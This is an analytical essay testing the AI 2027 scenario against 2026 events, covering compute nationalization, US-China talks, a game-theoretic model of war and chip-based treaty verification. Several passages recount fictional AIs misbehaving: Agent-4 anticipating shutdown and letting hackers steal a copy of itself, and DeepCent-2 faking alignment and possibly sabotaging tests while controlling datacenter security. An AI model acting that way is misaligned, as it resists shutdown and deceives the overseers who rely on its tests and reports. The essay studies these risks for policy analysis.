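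The two companies' different approaches to safety may partly explain this. OpenBrain has spent months rebuilding its models so that people or older models can check them. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned too, but it chooses a safety method that isn't supposed to reduce performance much. The multipliers also leave out the half of AI progress that comes directly from using more compute, where OpenBrain's advantage would be larger.

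### Could the President use the Act this way?

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 as the United States mobilized for the Korean War, lets the President require companies to put orders needed for national defense ahead of their other work. It also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. A government lawyer could argue that computing is a service and a datacenter is a facility, and that the President can therefore order OpenBrain's rivals to run OpenBrain's jobs first.

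In the story, the President goes further, effectively closing five companies' most advanced projects and having them sell most of their compute to a competitor. The original Act included a power to requisition private property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A year earlier, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorized it. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. An order to give OpenBrain's work priority would therefore have a much stronger legal basis than a forced sale, although it could have nearly the same effect if it took up most of a rival's capacity.

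Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a note to the August chapter that using the Act against unwilling chief executives would be "a huge political and legal nightmare." In November the executives cooperate, accepting token payments instead of suing or holding out for enormous sums. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain, and the executives get seats on an expanded Oversight Committee with five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

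The story therefore never tests whether the Act permits the transfer. Nobody with a strong reason to challenge it does so.

The companies have reasons to agree. They are losing to OpenBrain and tried in July to get it regulated. They also trust its safety record less than OpenBrain does, and joining gives them some control over what it builds. But all five have to accept. If each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. Directors who handed over expensive datacenters for a token sum would also have to answer to their shareholders.

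Harms considers a partial nationalization plausible, though he thinks reports of a Chinese lead would drive it. He expects it to take time and sees employees' loyalty to their own companies and chief executives as a major obstacle. In the scenario, however, OpenBrain has to receive the extra compute within weeks. If a single lawsuit led a judge to suspend the transfer, OpenBrain could be left with a weaker model and only twice China's compute.

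### One front-runner or several?

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain about six months ahead of its American competitors, which in July 2027 release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. None of them can take its place when it slows down in October.

In late 2026 the leading companies are much closer together. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is worth roughly four months. Eight days after Fable's release, Epoch AI (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it. Fable scored an average of 17 percentage points higher on tasks from Epoch's own work, and the companies'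 unreleased models may be further apart, but none of this evidence suggests that any company has a six-month lead.

Harms predicted this in April 2025, when he called the assumption of a single front-runner "very wrong." Researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets, all of which help those behind catch up. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the gaps to widen instead, once the leader could use its best model to build the next one. That could still happen in 2027.

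The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* instead gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind. The scenario was written in a training programme for AI safety researchers with help from the AI 2027 team. After the Agent-4 memo leaks, the two rivals merge under the Elaris name. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous, but the White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and has it shut down.

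In that version, the President uses the Defense Production Act in the opposite direction, to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. The United States doesn't have to fall back on a model like Safer-1, because another company already has a strong model that looks more trustworthy.

Close competition would therefore make shutting down a suspect model less damaging to the country but more damaging to the company that owns it. OpenBrain's leaders would vote knowing that a shutdown would put an American rival in first place within weeks. The government would have to restrain several companies at once or choose a winner among them. The losers would also have more to give up than the trailing companies in AI 2027, so they would have a stronger reason to sue.

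In the alternative scenario, the United States still falls behind China, mostly because Agent-4 sees the shutdown coming and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, which speeds up DeepCent's research. Harms objects to the slowdown ending on similar grounds, because he expects Agent-4 to foresee a shutdown and escape as a precaution. If it escaped to China, the vote to slow down would give DeepCent the model that OpenBrain had just stopped using.

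### China's lag and its share of the chips

The real gap between the two countries is wider than the two-month gap DeepCent reaches in the story. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a November essay that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6–12 months (excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym 2026). In the story, DeepCent is also about six months behind in mid-2026, but it catches up partly by stealing Agent-2 in February 2027 and partly through spies who pass on later research.

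Without the theft, a three-month setback would still leave the United States with part of its six-to-twelve-month lead, and the President would not need to take anyone's compute to stay ahead of China. The step is therefore most necessary if Chinese espionage has been very successful. Harms doubts that China would use up its agents on stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, when it could keep collecting research secrets. He still thinks China could be level or even ahead by August 2027 because of better algorithms and a single centralized project.

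A short slowdown may not be enough. In the scenario, OpenBrain solves its alignment problem in about three months, but Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, argued in December 2026 that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long." If he is right, the compute transfer could protect a pause of a few months, but the United States would still need an agreement with China.

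The scenario's compute shares look broadly realistic, though the best public estimates cover only part of the world's chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributed about 75% of the computing power in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China as of March 2025. China's share is 1.5 times what it is in the story, and it would reduce OpenBrain's advantage after the transfer to 3.3 to one.

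American export policy has also been less consistent than in the scenario, where nearly every change Washington makes tightens its controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chips, which are more powerful than any it had previously been allowed to sell to China. A government that wanted to rely on a compute advantage in 2027 would have to stop such sales well in advance, because chips already delivered would keep working.

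Some critics reject the emphasis on compute altogether. They argue that if compute were usually decisive, the Chinese company DeepSeek would not be so prominent, and Meta's Llama 4, which had far more computing power behind it, would have been an excellent model. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that brilliant people could make up for DeepSeek's shortage of chips. They think this stops once AI systems do all the research, because the ideas then depend on compute too. That reply is reasonable for late 2027 in the story, but it applies only if AI has taken over the research. If people still supplied important ideas, a fivefold advantage in chips would be less reliable, and the American recovery would be less certain.

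### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic, one of the two leading companies, voluntarily slowed down. Lotz (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In the passage that StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei explained that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. No incident had prompted the decision.

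Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. In a reaction Lifland published the next day, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about one day for every two to three weeks Anthropic waits. During the delay, Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research, and its competitors can keep training.

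Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own research on AI capabilities. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both ideas in the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI improves once it automates research. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Both effects are larger than that of the training delay but far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might add. Researchers lose little during each wait because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

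OpenBrain gives up much more than Anthropic did. It stops using the model that is already doing its research, and the replacement is less than a third as fast. Anthropic's decision therefore supports only a small part of this step. It shows that a leading company can accept a short delay even when a rival is level with it and no government requires the delay, but Anthropic has not had to give up its best model because of a suspicion.

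In their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading companies warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. If OpenAI announced its own delay, Anthropic would lose less ground by slowing down, but if OpenAI used the six weeks to pull ahead, other companies would learn that slowing down alone puts them at a disadvantage.

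### What the advantage does to the chances of a deal

By December 2027 the two countries' models are about equally good, but OpenBrain has more compute and should pull ahead over the following months. So China would gain most from an agreement that stopped both sides immediately, while the United States would gain most by waiting. The United States has just reorganized its AI industry to get this compute advantage, and a mutual slowdown would prevent the country from using it.

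The American slowdown would hardly look like a slowdown to Chinese leaders. OpenBrain has given up a dangerous model, but the US government has concentrated half of the world's AI compute in a single project and is sabotaging China's project. Chinese leaders have good reason to fear an opponent that is preparing to win, and in the story they consider war.

By February the United States has regained its lead, and the President decides to race. He reasons that China may not go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. The decision is reckless, but a leader who thinks he is winning could plausibly make it.

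The United States would still gain something from a deal, even as the stronger side. Safer-3 is not certain that it can control its successors, and it advises that more time would reduce the danger. But the President would have to weigh that uncertain risk against an advantage he can measure every month.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls." He rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Chinese officials could easily read this as an invitation to cooperate while staying behind. Lifland would begin with an American pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to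 China, and would try to slow China down as well. The President in the story makes no such opening gesture. After the December talks, he tightens export controls again and imposes new controls on chips.

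## Step three: the December 2027 talks fail

In December 2027, American and Chinese diplomats discuss five options for handling the AI race. They end up doing nothing, the only option that doesn't require an agreement. In February 2028 the President chooses to race rather than compromise. In June a summit breaks down because the Americans say China's AI is deceiving its makers and the Chinese don't believe them.

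All of this is easy to believe. Two governments can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war if one of them is gaining strength and neither trusts the other to comply. In real diplomacy in 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also set no limit on AI development, though they met three times and agreed to talk about AI.

### What China and the United States want

By December the two countries' models are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute. Chinese leaders increasingly fear that the United States will build a lead they can never close. They want both countries to slow down and are considering war if they can't get that.

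The threat has some substance. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Communist Party members are already discussing a blockade or invasion of Taiwan in mid-2026 as a way to cancel out the West's advantage, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. By December 2027, China has been preparing to invade anyway.

The scenario gives less detail about American aims, but they are easy to infer. The United States' position improves with time, so it would sign only if the deal were worth more than the lead it expects to have in a few months, or if it feared war or its own AI enough to give up that lead.

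### The five options

Doing nothing lets the United States turn its extra compute into a lead. China keeps its project and avoids backing down in public, but it falls further behind every month. Both countries continue to risk war and losing control of their AI. OpenBrain's current model, Safer-1, is still misaligned, and DeepCent comes to suspect that its own model is too.

War would help China only if it quickly destroyed the American advantage. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off new chips, including those China smuggles in, but the chips already in OpenBrain's datacenters would keep running. In the story, those existing chips are enough to put the United States ahead within two months. To stop them, China would have to attack datacenters on American soil and risk nuclear retaliation. The United States has no reason to start a war, since it can get most of what it wants by waiting.

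A complete pause would suit China best, because it would stop the race while the two sides' models are equally capable and leave OpenBrain's extra chips idle. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes an international body to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. He acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

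That difficulty would be severe in December 2027, when OpenBrain is a month away from its first aligned model. Pausing all research would leave both countries with models they could not trust, but if the pause exempted safety research, each country could use the exemption to disguise ordinary research.

The diplomats could also agree to merge the two projects. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention two precedents that would divide power very differently. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, each member country has one vote. In Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, votes followed investment, which at first gave the United States a majority. If compute counted as investment, OpenBrain would bring 50% of the world's total and China 10%, so the Americans would hold five-sixths of the votes. If each country had one vote, the Americans would lose that advantage as soon as they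 signed. A merger would also require both countries to open their projects to each other just after securing them against each other's spies.

An international regulator would be the least demanding option, since each country would keep its own project. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and an AI equivalent would check models for misalignment and for abilities with military uses. But OpenBrain could pass every inspection and still pull ahead, so China's main fear would remain unless the regulator could also cap compute or slow research.

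The two governments would also have to agree on whose regulator it was. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes them building separate institutions. At a June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favoring AI growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai.

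### Why the diplomats settle for nothing

AI 2027 says that "the main problem is not technical but political." Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in. Both have been developing ways to verify an agreement. Their engineers think these methods would probably work, but their leaders are not convinced that the methods would guarantee the other side's honesty.

The doubt about verification is partly technical, whatever AI 2027 calls it. If one mistake could decide the race, a leader has reason to hesitate when an engineer says verification will probably work. China also has more to fear from a small mistake. If each side hid a tenth of its chips from inspectors, OpenBrain's hidden chips would equal half of all the AI compute in China, while China's would equal a fiftieth of OpenBrain's compute.

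Pride is also a plausible obstacle. China would be asking for mercy from a country that is sabotaging its datacenters, and the President would be giving up an advantage he had gained a month earlier by closing five American companies' projects.

When the talks end, the United States tightens export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that report their location, among other things. Similar devices could help verify a treaty, but China would see these as another American restriction.

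### The President chooses to race

In February 2028 the President asks Safer-3 for a way forward. OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of it at 75 times human speed, and it sets out three strategies:

- *Do nothing.* The United States keeps its AI bottled up while China lets its own AI improve itself and puts it to work in the army and the economy. China ends up with an overwhelming advantage.
- *Race.* The United States eventually becomes strong enough to defeat China militarily or to bring down its government from within. China may see this coming and start a war, possibly a nuclear one, and it is already making vague threats.
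- *Make a deal.* Each country gets most of what it wants, avoids war and has more time to manage the change. They might introduce AI into the economy more slowly, for example, and use it more for peaceful purposes than for weapons.

"Do nothing", which in December meant that both countries carried on without an agreement, now means that the United States holds back alone. That makes it the least attractive option and leaves the President to choose between victory and compromise. After consulting his advisers and the Oversight Committee, he chooses victory, under the slogan "We win, they lose," which AI 2027 takes from the investor Marc Andreessen.

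DeepCent-1 makes similar arguments in Beijing. Both countries then set up special economic zones where AI systems can build robot factories without the usual bureaucracy. OpenBrain starts buying car factories to convert, and it expects production of new robots and machines to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. The Pentagon has first claim on them. The decision to race makes a later deal harder to reach, because each month adds weapons that the other side would want removed.

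A president who expects to win could well choose this, but the choice is harder to defend than it looks, because Safer-3 is offering a deal when the United States could get good terms.

### The June summit

When the two governments meet again in June 2028, superintelligent AIs steer the talks on both sides. Safer-4 advises some American delegates through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates use laptops connected to DeepCent-2.

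Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts and offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They would probably refuse even if they partly believed the warning, because anyone with the weights could copy their best model.

The Americans then propose tests designed by Safer-4 that China can run in its own datacenters. China has older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The talks get no further after the Americans ask whether DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged the tests and how long it has been in charge of security at those datacenters.

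Neither side has given the other any useful evidence. Both an aligned DeepCent-2 and a misaligned one that controlled the computers running the tests would pass them, so the result should hardly change anyone's mind. The American warning gives China no better evidence, because Washington would benefit from making China distrust its best model whether or not the model was dangerous.

To find out whether DeepCent-2 could be trusted, China would have had to test it on computers it had never controlled, before deploying it in the army and using it to advise the government. By June, China's leaders have had months of good advice from the model and "mountains of convincing evidence" that it is trustworthy. The talks' failure is plausible because these leaders would have to accept a rival's word over their own experience and admit that the AI they had trusted with their security was an enemy.

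### How a deal that beats war can still fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when they could divide the same prize without the losses of a war. One of his answers was that a government cannot bind itself to keep a promise after it becomes stronger. Another was that rivals can disagree about who would win.

A small example with invented numbers shows how both problems arise here. Suppose the two countries are dividing influence over the future, worth 100 points. The winner of a war takes everything, and each country loses 15 points by fighting. In December 2027 the odds are even, so each country can expect 50 − 15 = 35 points from a war. By June 2028 the American chance of winning has risen to 90%.

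| | December 2027 | June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the United States wins a war | 50% | 90% |
| Value of war to the United States | 35 | 75 |
| Value of war to China | 35 | −5 |
| American share in a deal that both prefer to war | 35 to 65 | 75 to 100 |
| Chinese share in such a deal | 35 to 65 | 0 to 25 |

In December an even split would give each country 50 points. But by June the United States could get at least 75 by threatening to fight, so it would be tempted to tear up the agreement. Chinese leaders can see this in advance. They can expect 35 points if they fight at once but at most 25 if they wait. Unless something prevents the United States from using its growing strength, China has a reason to attack early, even though both countries would do much better with the even split than with war.

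More generally, the weakening country has a reason to attack early when

rise in the rival's chance of winning × value of the prize > combined cost of the war

Here that is 0.4 × 100 = 40, which is more than 30. If the danger of nuclear escalation raised each side's cost to 30 points, the combined cost would be 60, which is more than 40, and the reason would no longer hold. This may be the best explanation of why China threatens war for months in the story but never starts one.

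By waiting, the United States gets at least 75 points if China holds back and 35 if China attacks. The even split is better only if the chance of an attack is above 62.5%. If China offered the Americans 60 points, the threshold would still be 37.5%. A president who thinks China probably won't attack will therefore wait, as the president in the scenario does.

The danger of losing control of AI changes this calculation. Racing might end with an AI in charge and both countries left with nothing. If a deal would remove that danger, the even split would be better for the United States once the chance of that outcome passed one in three, even if China never threatened anyone. Whether leaders believe in misalignment therefore matters as much here as it did in the committee's October vote, when it was in doubt.

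The two sides can fail to reach a deal because they disagree about their relative strength, even if the balance of power isn't shifting. If the Americans already believed in December that they had a 90% chance of winning, they would demand at least 75 points. If the Chinese thought the odds were even, they would demand at least 35. Those demands add up to 110 points, but there are only 100 to share.

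Cheating needs one more set of numbers. Suppose both countries agree to pause and split the prize evenly. A country that secretly keeps training gets 80 points if inspectors miss it and 20 if they catch it. Honesty pays only when

50 > 80 − 60 × (chance that inspectors catch the cheating)

so inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheating. If engineers put the chance at 70%, the pause should hold. But if the leaders believe it is 40%, each expects the other to cheat, and neither signs.

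The example can also include the fear of looking weak. If signing lost each leader 15 points at home, the even split would be worth 35 to each, no more than war. The obstacles in the story are therefore enough to explain why the talks fail, and better inspection would remove only one of them.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Real leaders have met far more readily than those in the scenario, whose contacts in August 2027 produce no result. The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, their presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

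Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and the two sides agreed to start again. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they would develop a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors," such as terrorists and criminals. He said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead." A common enemy makes agreement easier, but the protocol would not restrict what either government builds.

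Washington may also value the talks for what it learns from them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' argument that the talks offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

Xi made his return visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Officials had already held the first round of the dialogue as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

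Neither president wanted to slow down. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both had rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to do so. In November, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is an important difference from the story's December, when China asks for a slowdown because it expects to lose.

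On November 10, Bessent said the two countries would also share methods of testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

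| Meeting | Talks and channels | Limits on using AI | Limits on developing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First government talks on AI | None | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | None new | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to resume talks | None | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and an incident channel | None | None |
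| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Plans to share testing methods | Humans take part in major military decisions | None |

The limits on use are worth having, but they would not have helped at the fictional June summit, where human delegates are formally in charge but their AI advisers still steer the talks. The incident channel might help more. If an AI system attacked another country's computers on its own, a quick message could keep that country from mistaking it for a government attack. The channel would reduce the risk of accidental war, but it would not make China less afraid of falling behind.

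Chips remain the harder subject. In May, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. One condition was that the chips pass through the United States for testing, and Fudan University noted that this increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. In the story, Chinese leaders refuse to hand over DeepCent-2's weights because they similarly distrust American motives. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for Chinese companies that rent chips in overseas datacenters.

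On November 30 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact," which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Britain plans to pursue it in 2027 while chairing the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Serious talks would then take place in the same year as the fictional ones. But Trump had rejected global rules less than two weeks before Burnham's proposal, and the compact's main points would not stop the United States or China from outpacing the other.

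### How to tell whether talks are succeeding

A commitment that required either side to give something up would be better evidence of whether the two countries will reach a deal than the number of summits, which is a poor guide. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug at their last meeting, alongside unresolved disputes over chips.

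The incident channel offers an early test. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Published rules would be progress, and a prompt warning that embarrassed the country sending it would be much greater progress. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) recommends reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours.

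The same essay notes that governments usually begin with narrow, practical measures, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. It finds that rules and proposals in several countries, including China and the United States, single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations or more. If both governments published the same threshold and tested every model above it before release, they would have a base for stricter measures. A cap on training or compute would be the first measure to limit development itself.

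Other signs would bear directly on the problems that defeat the fictional diplomats:

- The United States trades something it values, such as an easing of chip controls, for a limit that China accepts, or China makes a similar offer. New chip restrictions before each summit would point the other way.
- Officials responsible for AI companies and the armed forces join the talks, which so far have run largely through trade and finance officials.
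- Each country lets outsiders test one of its advanced models on computers that the model has never controlled.
- Leaders describe a limit as something their own country needs, so that accepting it doesn't look like surrender.

All of this would have to happen while both governments still think they could lose the race. Once one of them is confident of winning, as the President is by February 2028, it has much less reason to sign.

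## Step four: checking an agreement through chips

When the December 2027 talks fail, engineers in both countries already think they could verify an agreement. AI 2027 describes four ways to do so. The governments could spy on each other, send inspectors to make sure chips stay off, attach devices that report what the chips are doing, or use AI to tell whether officials are lying.

Inspectors could probably detect a very large secret project with methods that exist today. They would have more trouble showing that a declared datacenter was following the rules, because the devices for that are still in development. As AI gets better at research, a small hidden project could achieve more, so the same checks would give less protection in December 2027 than a year earlier.

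### Spying, switching off and lie detection

Spying is the cheapest method, since both governments already do it. Agents, hackers and satellites would look for signs that the other country was running a large training job. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this the easiest of the four methods to evade, because a country could train a model on a hidden server with very tight security.

How easily a secret datacenter can be found depends largely on its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development and estimates what its inspectors could find. It measures computing power in H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. A site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and intelligence services could probably locate one with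 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. With cooling and other equipment, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts, as much as a large factory, but 100 would fit in an ordinary office building.

A satellite can find a datacenter, but it can't show whether the chips are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. To find out, a government needs someone inside the building or access to its network. In the story, both projects have such good security by December 2027 that their cyberwar is deadlocked, so spying is least effective when the diplomats need it.

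If both countries agreed to stop using their AI chips, inspectors would only have to confirm that the machines were off, and they can be much surer of that than of what a running chip is doing. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this the most reliable option but extremely costly. The Americans would have to idle seven times as much compute as the Chinese. Both countries would lose AI services they depend on, and undeclared chips would keep running.

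Scher and colleagues instead treat switching chips off as a fallback. Under their draft, most chips keep working, but if inspectors can't rule out forbidden work at a site, its operator has to power down the chips there. This gives datacenter owners who want to stay in business a reason to make the monitoring succeed.

Lie detection doesn't work well enough today for each side to verify the agreement simply by asking the other's officials whether their country is cheating. The US National Research Council calculated in 2003 that a polygraph able to catch eight of ten spies in a workforce of 10,000 would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees. Kokotajlo and colleagues think advanced AI might solve the problem, but they expect politicians to resist a technology that would make it harder for them to lie.

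Even a perfect detector would reveal only what a person believed, so a government could hide a secret project by not telling the officials who would be questioned about it. Both sides would also need to trust the AI that designed the detector, and in December 2027 neither country has a model it can fully trust.

### A device that both sides could trust

Hardware-enabled mechanisms would let both countries keep their chips running. AI 2027 describes a scheme "along the lines of FlexHEGs" (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed box with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. The two countries would have to complete five steps before they could rely on such boxes.

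The two countries would begin by registering their most advanced chips with each other. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, the register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. Each country would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A chip that a country left off the register would never get a box, so inspectors would have to compare the register with factory output and sales records.

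Next, engineers from both countries would design the device together. Neither government would accept one that the other had designed alone, since it might contain a hidden way to spy on the chips or shut them down. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so that anyone can look for backdoors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that a common standard would also help, because each country would have fewer designs to examine. Both sides would then have to watch the factories, since someone could still tamper with a batch during manufacturing even if the design were safe.

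The finished box has two main parts. The first, the *guarantee processor*, sits inside the box between the AI chip and the outside world, and can read the data and instructions that pass between them. It signs its reports with a secret key so nobody can forge them. Thousands of these processors can combine their counts to prove, for example, that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

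The *secure enclosure* around the processor protects it from interference. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive one also immediately erases the secret keys and, if the countries want, blows microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider tamper evidence enough to check what a country has done, as long as the country cannot secretly open many of the enclosures. To guarantee what a country will do, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker gets past the controls. The difference would matter a great deal in the story, because at DeepCent's pace in February 2028, one month brings 12.5 years of ordinary progress. If an inspector found broken seals after a month, the cheating country might already have won.

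The fourth step is for foreign inspectors to supervise the installation. Otherwise, a technician could leave a second data cable outside the box or seal in a weaker chip than the one on the register. Finally, inspectors would return regularly to look for damage and recount the chips.

Petrie and colleagues add that the processors could require a software update about every three months and block the chip if the update did not arrive. This would keep security up to date, but it raises the question of who approves the updates. If both governments had to approve them, either one could shut down the other's datacenters by refusing.

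The cost of the boxes themselves would be tolerable, and small compared with the cost of turning off the chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that companies might accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% if top leaders wanted it.

In AI 2027, AI systems supply the plan and are confident that a "reasonably aggressive" version of it could work if both sides allow joint design and regular inspection. But the two countries would then rely on untrustworthy AI to design the controls on the chips it runs on. Human engineers would need to check every part of the design, and they work far more slowly than the AIs.

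### Location tracking without a treaty

After the talks fail, the United States imposes tamper-resistant devices that track location, among other things. These include some of the hardware a treaty would need, but they come without the shared design, the mutual register and the joint inspections.

Location tracking is the most developed of these functions. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Because light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

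greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, so it can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, but he could extract the chip's key and put it in another device that stayed in Singapore. Location tracking therefore also needs an enclosure that protects the key, and tracking doesn't show what the chip is computing.

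In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification on AI chips subject to export controls. Two months later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore the idea. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays. This part of the scenario could easily happen by 2027.

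China's reaction to a tracking device imposed by Washington is easy to predict from its reaction to the proposals. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator cited them when it summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. An imposed device would give the United States information about chips in China and give China nothing in return. It would also miss chips that China made itself or had smuggled in before the rule. If American officials later offered a similar device as part of a treaty, Chinese engineers would have good reason to start again with a new design.

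### What a hidden 5% could do

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect both countries to keep some secret datacenters whatever they sign. They think an agreement could survive this, because AI research depends on compute:

speed of hidden research = hidden share of compute × speed with all the compute

A cheating project with 5% of the compute available before would work at about 5% of the speed. Over a year, it would do only about 18 days' worth of full-speed research.

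Five percent of a country's compute is also a lot to hide. A forecast that accompanied AI 2027 put the world's AI compute at about 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. In the story, China has a tenth of that, or 10 million, so 5% would be 500,000, enough to fill fifty sites of a size that intelligence services could probably find. Newer chips each do the work of several H100s, so the sites would be physically smaller, but a country would still need many of these buildings.

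Whether a hidden project falls behind depends on how much research the agreement allows at the declared datacenters. If they continue safer research at half their old speed, a hidden project with 5% of the compute falls further behind every month. If they stop completely, only the hidden project advances. With 95% of compute declared, the declared datacenters stay ahead only if the agreement lets them work at more than about 5% of their former speed. A full pause therefore requires a much more thorough search for hidden chips than a slowdown does.

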